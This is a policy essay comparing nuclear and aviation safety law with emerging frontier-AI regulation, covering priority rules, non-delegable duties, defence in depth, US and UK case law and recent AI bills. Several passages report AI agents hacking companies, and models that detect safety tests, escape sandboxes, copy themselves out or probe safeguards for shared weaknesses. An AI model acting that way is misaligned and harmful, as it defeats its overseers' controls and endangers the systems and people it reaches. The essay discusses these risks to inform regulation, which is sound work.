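# Safety-First Duties, Non-Delegable Responsibility and Layered Safeguards for Frontier AI Developers

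## What the three duties are and why they are proposed for AI

A single failure in nuclear power or civil aviation can kill hundreds of people, and governments regulate companies in both industries before anything goes wrong. Three duties recur in that regulation. A safety-first duty requires a company to rank safety above other objectives such as output, cost or speed, either always or up to a stated level of protection. Under a non-delegable duty, the company can give a task to somebody else, but any breach is still the company's own fault. The third duty, defence in depth, requires successive layers of protection, so that the failure of one layer does not by itself cause serious harm.

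In 2026, a government minister, aviation experts and a former OpenAI safety lead called for rules of this kind for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

### One flight, three duties

In WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), David Robinson, who had left OpenAI after three and a half years, described a mechanic who has slept badly and ticks the wrong box before a commercial flight, but fail-safes catch the mistake. Robinson used the example to explain redundancy, but with a few added details it illustrates all three duties.

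Suppose the mechanic works for a repair firm that the airline hired, and a second inspector finds a doubtful brake reading twenty minutes before departure. The safety-first duty obliges the airline to hold the flight, even though the delay costs money and the reading may well turn out to be harmless. If the aircraft had left with a faulty brake, the airline could not have excused itself to the regulator by blaming the repair firm. It might recover its losses from the firm under their contract, but the airline would still be in breach, because its duty is non-delegable. The second inspector is one layer of defence in depth, along with a warning light in the cockpit and a second braking circuit.

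The safety-first duty sets the goal, the non-delegable duty determines who is responsible for meeting it, and defence in depth governs how the company builds the protection. The three depend on each other. On an ordinary day a spare layer only costs money, so a company that is allowed to put punctuality above safety has a reason to cut it. Layers also divide the work among designers, contractors, inspectors and crews, and unless the law makes one party responsible, any of them can assume that someone else is dealing with the problem.

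Layered safeguards help only to the extent that they fail independently. If three safeguards each fail once in every hundred times they are needed, and one failure does not make another more likely, all three will fail together once in a million times. But if a shared cause, such as the same tired mechanic servicing all three, disables them together once in every thousand times, the combined failure rate rises to about one in a thousand. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and a fourth layer with the same weakness would hardly reduce the rate.

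*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI. It rejects a "unitary model", the search for one extremely dependable safety technique, in favour of defence in depth, because no known technique is dependable enough. The benefit of multiple layers then depends on whether AI safety techniques fail in the same ways.

### Who holds the duties in nuclear power and aviation

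In nuclear power, the duties fall on the licence holder, the organisation that has the regulator's permission to run a particular plant. This is usually an electricity company or its subsidiary. It normally did not design the reactor and often hires contractors to repair it, but it still has what nuclear law calls prime responsibility, which means that the organisation running a hazardous activity answers for its safety ahead of regulators, suppliers and contractors.

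Aviation divides the work between manufacturers and airlines. A manufacturer, such as Boeing or Airbus, needs approval for the design of each aircraft type and for how it builds the aircraft. An airline needs its own certificate before it may carry passengers. It is responsible for training its crews and for the condition of its fleet, even when it hires an outside workshop for maintenance.

The regulators are mostly national. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects reactors in the United States, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation does in Britain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft designs, manufacturers and airlines, and runs the country's air traffic control. Two United Nations-linked bodies, the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), set international standards but do not issue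 licenses.

An AI developer does not fit neatly into either industry's scheme. A company that trains a model and runs it on its own servers is both manufacturer and operator. If it publishes the model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), anyone with enough computing power can become an operator, and the developer can no longer switch the model off.

### Frontier models, developers and frameworks

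"Most capable" is too vague for a statute, so legislators identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year face stricter requirements. The EU AI Act's safety requirements start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver.

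The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, July 2026) also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations and counts later fine-tuning towards the total. It then classifies developers by their revenue and AI spending. Over 36 months, a "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. The bill is not yet final. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was rewriting it and might go ahead without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte.

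These laws address catastrophic risk, which the FRONTIER Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must result from one of a few listed causes, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. A safety framework is the developer's written account of how it assesses and reduces such risks. SB 53 calls this a "frontier AI framework" and requires every large developer to publish one on its website.

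### Duties to disclose, to follow a process and to reach a result

A disclosure duty requires a developer to share information with the public or with particular recipients. SB 53 requires a developer to publish its framework and to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) describes a similar duty to provide a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time the model is deployed. A developer breaches duties like these if it fails to disclose the information, discloses it late or gives false information, however safe the model is.

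A process duty requires the developer to carry out certain steps. A developer that takes them all has complied, even if its model later does harm. SB 53 also contains a process duty. According to Kodama and Chen, a large developer that departs from its own published framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers may sign to show compliance with the AI Act, commits signatories to giving model evaluators adequate access and recommends at least twenty business days before release.

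A result duty specifies the outcome a developer must achieve and lets the developer choose the steps. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this with its standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which licensed private assessors would apply to very large developers. Mitigation is acceptable when it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard concerns results, but it does not put safety first, because large enough benefits could justify a high risk.

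Some duties fall between these types. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory chooses its own security goal, but the goal must cover at least non-state outside attackers and insiders, including a model that copies itself out of the company's systems. The signatory must take measures adequate to meet that goal. A Senate draft described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) combines a duty of care with a federal power to stop a release. Under a duty of care, a court usually decides after the event whether the company behaved as a careful one would have.

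The distinction matters because a developer could publish a framework with few requirements and follow it fully while its model stays dangerous. The developer would still satisfy a duty to disclose and a duty to follow its own process. Setting minimum contents for the framework narrows this gap, and a result duty closes it if someone can measure the result. Any of the three original duties can take any of these forms. For example, a law could require a company to declare that safety comes first, give its safety staff a veto over releases, or keep risk within a fixed limit.

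### The case for borrowing

By one common definition, a safety-critical system is one whose failure could cause loss of life or significant property damage. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that frontier AI meets this definition in some deployment contexts. Two security breaches in 2026 made the concern more concrete. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer. Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* mentions an AI that broke into an Australian government healthcare website.

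In an essay for The Atlantic, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*, Robinson wrote that AI companies work with far less redundancy and rigour than nuclear plants, although an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any one meltdown. He wants the companies to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, whose fields learned their lessons through thousands of deaths.

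Hassan Shahidi, head of the non-profit Flight Safety Foundation, drew a similar lesson from accidents in The Straits Times' *AI industry can learn from aviation and nuclear safety*. He urged AI companies not to wait for a catastrophe before building their safety architecture, and proposed carrying over rigorous pre-deployment testing and investigations that look for causes without assigning blame. He also argued that people adopt a technology more willingly when they trust that somebody is managing its risks. Days earlier, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, had similarly said that layers of safeguards and standards give people the confidence to use a technology, as Lee reported in *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust* (2026).

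Aviation's growth gives this argument some support. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies*, which argues that aviation is a better model for AI than nuclear weapons, describes a nationwide halt to US flights in autumn 2026, after bad data had disrupted radar and radio links. More than 3,500 aircraft landed safely over four hours under standing procedures, though the halt disrupted travel for as many as 1.5 million passengers. This shows a safety-first rule operating in an industry that carries five billion people a year, but it doesn't prove that the rule caused the industry's growth.

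David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times that AI regulation should be modelled on nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, American nuclear companies realised that one bad performer could destroy public confidence in all of them, so they set up a body to inspect one another. Victor separates two functions of regulation: learning about novel risks, and imposing binding rules with penalties. He thinks AI companies should start with learning, through a consortium of the few firms at the frontier, and he notes that peer review worked in nuclear power because the industry supplied the best experts. He discloses that he sits on the nuclear body's advisory board. His proposal is a good argument for creating a similar body for AI, but it gives less support to the three duties, which are binding rules.

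Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, also favours peer oversight, but he argues in Live Science that private coordination works only inside a wider system of transparency, verification and public authority. Without that system, he says, it can turn into a cartel or a public-relations exercise. Wheeler likewise argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* that the companies' own arrangements are not enough.

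The companies disagree about how binding the rules should be. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, has asked for binding regulation like that of cars, aeroplanes and drugs, modelled on agencies such as the FAA. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers a "lighter touch". The Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), which reports both positions, warns that the industry welcomes regulation as long as the industry designs it.

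*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Those on domestic safety treat the NRC and the FAA as possible blueprints for an AI regulator. One recommends "affirmative safety", a result duty under which a developer must show that it keeps certain risks below thresholds set in advance. Another examines nuclear liability law, which often channels claims to the plant operator.

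### Where the comparison strains

Hatz also collected the differences acknowledged in these works. AI is software, it changes at unprecedented speed, private companies lead its development, outsiders struggle to verify what it does, and there is no consensus about its risks like the one that followed Hiroshima. Many of the works concern weapons, treaties and rivalry between states, so some of these differences are weaker objections to duties within one country. A domestic regulator with the right powers can order a known company to open its records, whereas a treaty inspector may have to find a secret programme abroad.

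The lack of consensus does matter for domestic law, especially for the safety-first duty. Alan Tan, a professor of aviation law at the National University of Singapore, told The Straits Times that no one disputes the need for rigorous aircraft safety, but there is little agreement on how far safety should take priority in AI. An AI statute would have to impose a priority that is still disputed, whereas aviation regulators enforce one that the industry already accepts.

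Rapid development also keeps failure data scarce. Engineers can estimate how often a valve sticks when thousands of similar valves have been in use for years, and an airliner type flies for decades while its record of faults grows. An AI developer may replace or modify a model within months, and the old model's record is only a limited guide to a new one with abilities the old one lacked. Shahidi's advice not to wait for a catastrophe is surely right, but aviation learnt from its accidents, and a developer that follows this advice needs another source of evidence.

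AI is also harder to monitor than nuclear technology. Nuclear materials are easier to count than algorithms, as Bhardwaj concedes in Live Science, and a nuclear plant is harder to hide than a set of model weights. According to some of the works in Hatz's review, regulators can instead count computing hardware, which is tangible and comes from a few suppliers. The training thresholds in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act follow similar reasoning, but they measure the computation used to train a model, which is at best a rough proxy for how dangerous the model is.

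The most awkward difference is that an AI system may itself act against its safeguards. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* summarises an essay by Robinson, who fears that models may recognise a safety test, behave well in it and behave quite differently in use. He told WBOI that a model might become better at escaping its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers contain it, than people are at keeping it in. Legislators already take this risk seriously, and the FRONTIER Act's list of critical safety incidents includes a model's use of deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls.

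Nuclear plants and airports guard against saboteurs and hijackers, but these attackers are outsiders or disloyal employees, never the reactor or the aircraft itself. This difference particularly affects defence in depth. The earlier calculation gave three safeguards, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance of failing, a one-in-a-million chance of all failing together, but it assumed that each fails by accident. That assumption cannot be relied on when an AI system can probe its safeguards and look for a weakness they share.

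## How nuclear and aviation law puts safety first

Nuclear and aviation treaties, statutes and operating licences give safety special status, but their wording varies. Some clauses bind companies, some bind governments, and others set out what officials should weigh before making a decision. Hardly any specify how much a company must spend on safety, so courts and regulators have had to work that out.

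### The wording of the priority clauses

The *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (1994) is the main treaty on the safety of civil nuclear power stations. Under Article 10, each member state must take "appropriate steps" to ensure that organisations directly involved with nuclear installations adopt policies that "give due priority to nuclear safety". Due priority means the priority that is proper in the circumstances, which is weaker than first priority. The duty falls on the state, so a company that neglects safety does not itself breach the treaty. However, Article 9 obliges the state to ensure that the licence holder has prime responsibility for safety.

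The treaty's preamble calls it an "incentive Convention" and commits members to principles rather than detailed standards. Each state must report on what it has done under every article, and the other members discuss the reports at meetings held at least every three years.

Britain applies the phrase to companies through nuclear site licences. Condition 17 requires the licence holder to run management systems that give due priority to safety, according to the country's latest report, the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The United Kingdom's Tenth National Report* (2026). The report concedes that laws cannot easily prescribe leadership or culture, but they can prescribe how a company organises itself. At Sizewell C, a new power station in Suffolk, the licence requires a committee that gives the board independent advice on anything that may affect nuclear safety.

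The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses stronger wording. ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces the agency's definition of a safety culture, in which safety issues receive, "as an overriding priority", the attention "warranted by their significance". The definition prioritizes attention to safety issues, with more attention for more serious ones. A company could meet it by looking briefly at a minor fault and deciding not to fix it.

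The IAEA's draft guide *Leadership, Management and Culture for Safety* (2025) also applies the phrase to decisions. Owners should ensure that safety has "the overriding priority in decision-making", and a company's written safety policy should make clear that project schedules and overall performance do not override safety. This is more useful to an employee than a general statement of priority because it identifies the pressures the employee will face. But the guide consists of recommendations, and the agency was still editing it in August 2025.

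American aviation law has the strongest wording. Section 40101 of title 49 of the U.S. Code, the *Policy* section on air commerce, refers to "assigning and maintaining safety as the highest priority in air commerce". This is the first item in a list of matters that the Secretary of Transportation must consider in the economic regulation of airlines, and it places no duty on the airlines themselves. The next two items are more concrete. They require the Secretary to consider the safety implications of a new air service before authorising it, and to consider how to prevent established safety procedures from deteriorating.

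Section 44701 of the same title requires the head of the FAA, when prescribing a safety rule, to consider an air carrier's duty to provide service with the "highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". Congress assumed that airlines have this duty, but mentioned it here only as a factor to consider in rule-making. An airline's day-to-day obligations come from the detailed regulations. "Highest possible" is also less absolute than it sounds, because the public arguably has an interest in being able to fly at all.

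### Four rules the words can mean

If an engineer proposes a device that would make a plant slightly safer at considerable cost, the terms "due", "overriding" and "highest" priority do not settle whether the company must buy it. At least four rules are possible.

**Absolute priority** is the most literal reading of "overriding" and "highest". Under it, the company must take every measure that reduces the risk, whatever the cost.

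The law requires every nuclear plant to meet a minimum level of safety, whatever the cost. Cost is considered only for safety improvements beyond that minimum.

**Reasonable practicability.** The company must take the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

**Plain cost-benefit balance.** The company must take the measure only if its expected benefit is at least as large as its cost.

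#### Adequate protection in the United States

American nuclear law follows the floor rule. The leading case is *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), decided by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many challenges to government agencies. The case concerned backfits, which are changes that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) orders at a plant it has already licensed. A 1985 rule let the NRC order a backfit only if it would substantially increase protection and the increase justified the cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, argued that the Atomic Energy Act barred the NRC from considering cost in any backfit.

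The court rejected that argument but struck down the rule anyway. It found two separate powers in the Act. Section 182(a) requires the NRC to ensure "adequate protection" of public health and safety, and the NRC must ignore cost in doing so. Section 161 allows the NRC to demand more than adequate protection. The NRC doesn't have to use this second power, so it may use cost-benefit analysis to decide when to use it.

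The 1985 rule already exempted backfits that a plant needed to reach the existing minimum. The NRC told the court that cost would not excuse a plant from the standard, but that the agency would weigh costs before making the standard stricter. The judges found this flawed because it made cost central to defining adequate protection. The NRC has to ignore cost both when it decides what adequate protection requires and when it applies that standard to a particular plant, "notwithstanding any pleas of poverty".

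The court had several reasons for reading the Act this way. Section 182(a) does not mention cost, although Congress had written cost-benefit tests into other laws as early as 1936. In 1961 the Supreme Court had accepted that regulators could not consider a company's investment in a half-built reactor when deciding whether the reactor was safe to run. The commission itself had reasoned in 1973 that a nuclear plant "is no safer because it is needed". One of the three judges, Stephen Williams, declined to join this part of the opinion because he thought the two sides did not disagree about section 182(a).

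The NRC issued a new rule in 1988. According to its backfitting guidelines, the NRC now does not consider cost when ensuring, defining or redefining adequate protection, or when making a plant comply with existing requirements. The Union of Concerned Scientists sued again and lost. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989), the court held that the NRC had dealt with the ambiguities of the earlier rule.

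The minimum level of safety is only as strict as the regulator makes it. The D.C. Circuit accepted that adequate protection is not "zero risk" and that the NRC has to decide what the phrase means. A commission worried about cost could not openly give that as its reason, but it could still judge a modest level of protection adequate and justify it on safety grounds. The rule therefore depends heavily on an expert regulator willing to explain its reasoning.

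#### Gross disproportion in Britain

Britain's test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal considered the death of a miner after the side of an underground roadway collapsed. The mine owner had a defence if preventing the collapse had not been reasonably practicable. Lord Justice Asquith held that "reasonably practicable" was narrower than "physically possible". The owner had to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and would escape liability only by showing that these were grossly disproportionate to the risk.

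The nuclear regulator applies the same test, usually calling it ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"). The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero explains that a company must first follow established good practice in engineering and operation, which is often enough to satisfy the law. Where good practice is unclear or does not fully apply, the company must keep adding measures until it can show that the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate.

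British and American law place the burden of proof on different parties. In the United States, the NRC must show that the benefit of a safety upgrade (a "backfit") justifies its cost before requiring it at a plant that already provides adequate protection. In Britain, the company must justify not making further upgrades. When nobody can estimate a risk well, the American rule tends to leave the plant as it is, while the British rule tends to require the upgrade.

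Britain also has something like a minimum safety standard. Regulators rule out an activity if they consider its risks unacceptably high, unless there are exceptional reasons to allow it. They treat some low risks as "broadly acceptable" and stop pressing for improvements, although the legal duty to do what is reasonably practicable still applies.

The Court of Appeal did not say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, and the courts have never settled on a number. Guidance from the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's general workplace safety regulator, mentions factors suggested at the 1980s public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. These were about three for risks to workers and between two and ten for risks to the public, with higher figures for higher risks.

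#### Balance, and the combination of rules

The IAEA's *Fundamental Safety Principles* (2006) combines three requirements. Principle 4 requires the benefits of a nuclear facility to outweigh its radiation risks. Governments often weigh these only once, when they decide whether to have nuclear power at all. Principle 5 calls for the highest level of safety that operators can reasonably achieve, taking economic and social factors into account. Principle 6 adds fixed limits so that no individual bears an unacceptable risk.

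The agency explains why it needs all three. A facility could greatly benefit a whole country and still seriously endanger a few neighbours, which the limits prevent. But a company that only had to stay within the limits would have no reason to make easy improvements beyond them, so the agency also requires it to optimise. The FRONTIER Act's standard for very large AI developers, under which a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, resembles Principle 4 without the other two.

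### One upgrade under the four rules

Suppose a plant that will run for another 40 years could install a $20 million safety device that reduces the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by 1 in 100,000.

The device would avoid an expected loss of $10 billion ÷ 100,000 = $100,000 each year, or $4 million over the plant's remaining 40 years. It would cost the company $20 million, five times the expected benefit, to remove a 1 in 2,500 chance of an accident over that period.

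| Rule | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute priority | Does the device reduce the risk? | Required |
| Floor, with the plant below it | Does the plant need the device for adequate protection? | Required |
| Floor, with the plant already above it | Does the benefit justify the cost? | Not required |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of 10 | Is the cost more than $40 million? | Required |
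| Plain balance | Is the cost more than $4 million? | Not required |

Under the floor rule, whether the company must buy the device depends on the state of the plant as well as on the device. If the plant falls short of adequate protection and needs this device to reach it, the company must buy the device even at ten times the price. The NRC's 1985 rule let cost influence the choice among acceptable ways of reaching the floor, so the company could have chosen a cheaper device that did the same job. If the plant is already adequately protected, the NRC first asks whether the extra protection would be substantial and then compares it with the cost. This device would fail that comparison because it costs five times its benefit.

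In Britain, the answer depends on the factor. With a factor of ten, the company may have to spend up to $40 million, but with a factor of three the limit is $12 million and it can refuse the device. The break-even factor is five. The suggested factors rise with the existing level of risk, so the state of the plant matters in Britain too, though its effect is gradual.

The expected benefit also depends on the plant's remaining life. With four years left instead of 40, it drops to $400,000, and the device costs 50 times that. EDF, which operates Britain's older gas-cooled reactors, expects to close the last of them between 2027 and 2030, so they are close to this position. Even so, EDF decided in 2023 to fit an automatic system at Heysham 2 and Torness to stop water leaking into the reactors. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero describes the risk from such leaks as significant,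 so the benefit per year is presumably much larger than in this example.

The result also depends on whether future benefits are discounted, and at what rate. The $4 million figure treats a loss avoided in 40 years' time as equal to one avoided today, but economists normally discount later benefits. At 3 per cent a year, the total falls to about $2.3 million, and the company must still install the device if the factor is ten. At 5 per cent, the total falls to about $1.7 million, so the same factor gives a limit of $17 million and the company can refuse.

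The other choice is which losses to count. In its 1985 petition against the backfit rule, the Union of Concerned Scientists complained that the NRC's analysis left out the money a backfit saves by preventing an accident. The court struck down the rule on other grounds without deciding this point. Suppose only $3 billion of the $10 billion is harm to the public, and the rest is the loss of the plant and the electricity it would have produced. Counting only the public's share cuts the expected benefit to $1.2 million, and the device fails even the factor-of-ten test.

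The probability, though, is usually the least reliable number. If the device really cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 20,000, its expected benefit is $20 million and it passes a plain balance. A fivefold error in estimating the probability of a very rare event would not be surprising. Absolute priority avoids this problem because it depends only on whether the risk goes down, and a floor can avoid part of it by requiring specific equipment. A large disproportion factor gives some protection against underestimates, which may be its best justification.

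### Would literal priority forbid operation?

Absolute priority always requires the device in the table, which is its appeal, but it also requires any further device that reduces the risk, however slightly. Suppose a second device costs another $20 million and reduces the yearly chance of the accident by only 1 in 10 million. Its expected benefit over 40 years is $40,000, and an absolute rule still requires it. There will nearly always be a third device to add. Eventually the cheapest way to reduce the risk further is to shut the reactor down, and a company that literally put safety above everything else would never have started it.

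This objection to absolute priority is correct, and the nuclear texts explicitly avoid the problem. The IAEA's basic safety objective requires operators to protect people and the environment "without unduly limiting the operation of facilities". The D.C. Circuit quoted a Supreme Court remark that people drive cars and breathe city air without thinking of these activities as unsafe. When an old plant falls short of the standard, Article 6 of the *Convention on Nuclear Safety* calls for all reasonably practicable improvements to be made urgently. If these are not enough, the state should plan to close the plant as soon as practically possible, but the timing may take account of energy supply and the social and economic impact.

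The objection does not apply to the other three rules, which all define when a company may stop adding safeguards. It also allows a narrower kind of absolute priority. Once a company and its regulator have agreed on safe operating limits, using whatever cost test the law provides, staff can treat those limits as binding regardless of production. The people who set the limits have already weighed cost, so control room staff do not have to weigh it again.

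EDF derives operating limits for its British reactors from each station's safety case. When the condition of a plant is uncertain, staff follow a procedure called conservative decision-making, in which safety overrides commercial considerations. They put the plant into a known safe state before investigating.

In December 2023, a main steam valve failed as a reactor at Heysham 1, in Lancashire, was starting up, and part of the valve shot out in a jet of steam at 480°C. Nobody was standing nearby. EDF shut the reactor down. When it found that other valves of the same type might fail, it also shut down the second reactor at Heysham 1 and both reactors at Hartlepool, none of which had suffered the fault. It eventually replaced sixteen valve spindles. EDF gave up income from those three reactors because it suspected a fault, which is what an overriding priority for safety should mean in practice.

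But the investigation found that EDF had not fully acted on earlier warnings. A valve of the same design had failed in the same way at another power station in 1995, and the manufacturer had issued an instruction about the valves in 2008. EDF's stations received both warnings and replaced some of the spindles, but nobody issued the work orders to finish the job, and the records did not show which spindles were new. The company responded well to a visible emergency, yet for decades it had let a known weakness remain. A priority rule is easiest to follow when safety and production obviously conflict, and it helps less when a task is simply forgotten.

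### Did nuclear rules raise costs for little safety?

The second objection is that the current rules, even with their qualifications, have made nuclear power much more expensive without making it much safer. This complaint goes back at least to 1974, when an industry representative urged Congress to make the regulator show that added safety was worth the money and delay. In 1985 James Tourtellotte, who chaired the NRC's Regulatory Reform Task Force, reported that backfits had cost consumers billions of dollars, made plants harder to run and in some cases may have reduced safety.

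The last part of his complaint does not depend on putting a price on safety. New equipment can complicate a plant, distract its operators or interfere with something that already works. The 1985 rule required the NRC to examine this possibility for each backfit, along with eight other factors, such as the change in public risk, the radiation dose to workers and the cost of downtime.

The same NRC practice also had critics on the other side. In 1979, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident found that the old backfit rule, from 1970, had not made the NRC consider systematically whether older plants needed improvement. The D.C. Circuit cites both reports and notes that the commentators agreed at least that the rule had failed to make backfitting systematic.

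Both sets of critics may well have been right. The 1970 rule required the NRC to look for "substantial, additional protection" but provided no method for comparing upgrades. Without one, a regulator can order expensive changes at one plant and overlook cheap, valuable ones at the next. This suggests that the NRC needed a better way to choose upgrades, but it does not show that American plants were too safe overall.

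The objection is also hard to prove with numbers. A company knows exactly what it paid for a device, but the benefit is an avoided accident, and the value of that benefit depends on an estimated probability. Tourtellotte's figure of billions covers only the cost. A fair test would compare groups of upgrades by the risk each removed per dollar. It would also count the benefit to the owners, since a serious accident destroys the plant and may turn the public against every other plant.

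The cost complaint is strongest for low doses of radiation. The IAEA standards assume that every dose carries some risk. Together with the duty to reduce doses as far as is reasonable, this assumption can justify spending money to lower exposures that are already far below the legal limit. The agency admits that the health effects of low doses are uncertain. Some of this spending may therefore achieve nothing, but if low doses are harmful, removing the duty would expose workers and neighbours to a risk that is spread thinly over many people and almost impossible to detect.

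### The reforms since 2024

The US and UK governments have acted on the cost objection. The ADVANCE Act, which became law in July 2024, required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement to include regulating efficiently and without unnecessarily limiting the civilian use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The statement the NRC adopted in January 2025 still begins with protecting public health and safety, but it now refers to enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology through efficient licensing.

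Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, the group that brought the 1987 case, argued that the new mission in effect tells the NRC to enforce only the bare minimum of safety. He expects the NRC to keep enforcing that minimum but largely stop using its section 161 power to demand more. The Act does not say this, and its wording is close to the IAEA's condition about not "unduly limiting" operation, which has been part of international nuclear standards since 2006 without reducing them to a minimum. Still, the NRC never has to use its section 161 power, so a mission statement that discourages its use could have the effect Lyman fears, and a court could not easily object.

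President Trump went further in May 2025 with Executive Order 14300, in which he accused the NRC of trying to shield Americans from remote risks without proper regard for the downsides of such caution. The order sets an 18-month deadline for decisions on applications to build and operate new reactors. It directs the NRC to reconsider the assumption that every dose of radiation carries some risk and the associated duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. It also calls for a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations, with final rules due by November 2026.

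The NRC has since sped up its reviews. In December 2025 its staff completed the safety evaluation for a reactor that TerraPower plans to build in Kemmerer, Wyoming, in about 18 months instead of the 27 originally scheduled. Reviewers may have saved time by dropping duplicate work or by asking fewer hard questions, and the only way to tell is to assess the quality of the evaluation.

The order also directs the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety. This is lawful when the NRC sets requirements beyond adequate protection, because the 1987 ruling lets it consider any factor there. The order conflicts with the ruling, however, when the NRC defines adequate protection itself. The court held that the NRC may not consider economic cost in that definition, and it endorsed the commission's 1973 view that the benefits of a plant do not make it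 any safer. Neither the ADVANCE Act nor the order changed section 182(a), and an executive order cannot override a statute. The court also interpreted the statute without deferring to the NRC, so the ruling does not depend on the doctrine of judicial deference to agencies, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024.

The safety floor is more likely to be lowered by a new technical judgement. If the NRC concluded that low doses are less dangerous than it had assumed, it could relax a limit on health grounds alone, without citing cost. A challenger would then have to dispute the science. The change could be a legitimate correction or a way around the ruling, depending on the evidence and on how free the NRC's experts are to reach an unwelcome conclusion.

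The British government set up a Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce under John Fingleton, a former head of the competition regulator. The taskforce's final report, published in November 2025, blamed overlapping regulators and excessive caution for making nuclear plants extremely expensive to build in Britain. It made 47 recommendations and called for more proportionate decisions about risks that are already low. The government accepted the recommendations in principle. Environmental groups, including the Wildlife Trusts, attacked the proposals to loosen the protection of habitats around nuclear sites.

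The caution that the taskforce complains about persists even though the *Edwards* test excuses a company from any measure whose cost is grossly disproportionate. The company must prove the disproportion, with no agreed factor, to a regulator that can delay the whole project. Following established good practice is therefore often quicker, even when the test would not require a particular measure. Publishing a factor would make disproportion easier to prove without changing the legal duty. Raising the level of risk at which the duty begins would be a larger change, because current law requires companies to take cheap precautions even against very small risks.

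## How AI laws, bills and company charters rank safety

Nuclear law has four rules for deciding whether a company must pay for more safety: absolute priority for safety, a minimum standard that applies regardless of cost, reasonable practicability, and a simple balance of costs and benefits. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all passed laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, but none clearly adopts any of these rules. The laws mostly leave developers to write their own. A voluntary European code goes further, as did a New York clause that was later removed. The FRONTIER Act balances costs and benefits, but its test is weaker than the one nuclear regulators use.

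### State laws that hold a developer to its own rule

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. Under *California § 22757.12* (2025), the framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the mitigations that follow from testing against those thresholds, and a review of the mitigations before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. The developer chooses both the thresholds and the mitigations. It must review whether the mitigations are adequate, but the section does not forbid deployment if they are not.

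In California, each developer therefore writes its own priority rule. Suppose a strict company promises never to release a model that gives amateurs real help with a biological weapon, while a flexible company promises to weigh such help against the model's value to medicine. Both frameworks satisfy SB 53. The strict company has bound itself to near-absolute priority for safety and risks a fine if it breaks its promise. The flexible company would find its promise hard to break, so a cautious lawyer would recommend the flexible wording.

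A company with a strict framework can also loosen it later. SB 53 gives a developer 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification, but sets no standard for the justification. On paper, a company could drop a limit, release the model the next day and justify the change weeks later. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so a company may not advertise a strict limit while secretly applying a loose one.

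New York came much closer to a real standard. A State Senate print of the RAISE Act required large developers to implement appropriate safeguards and barred them from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or through conduct by a model with little human intervention that would be a serious crime if a person did it. The legislature kept this prohibition when it first passed the act in June 2025.

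"Unreasonable" has a long history in American negligence law. Under Judge Learned Hand's 1947 formula, failing to take a precaution is negligent if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm. By that formula, New York's bar was a cost-benefit test, although a court might have been stricter where thousands of lives were at stake. Either way, a developer could not have satisfied the bar just by following its own document.

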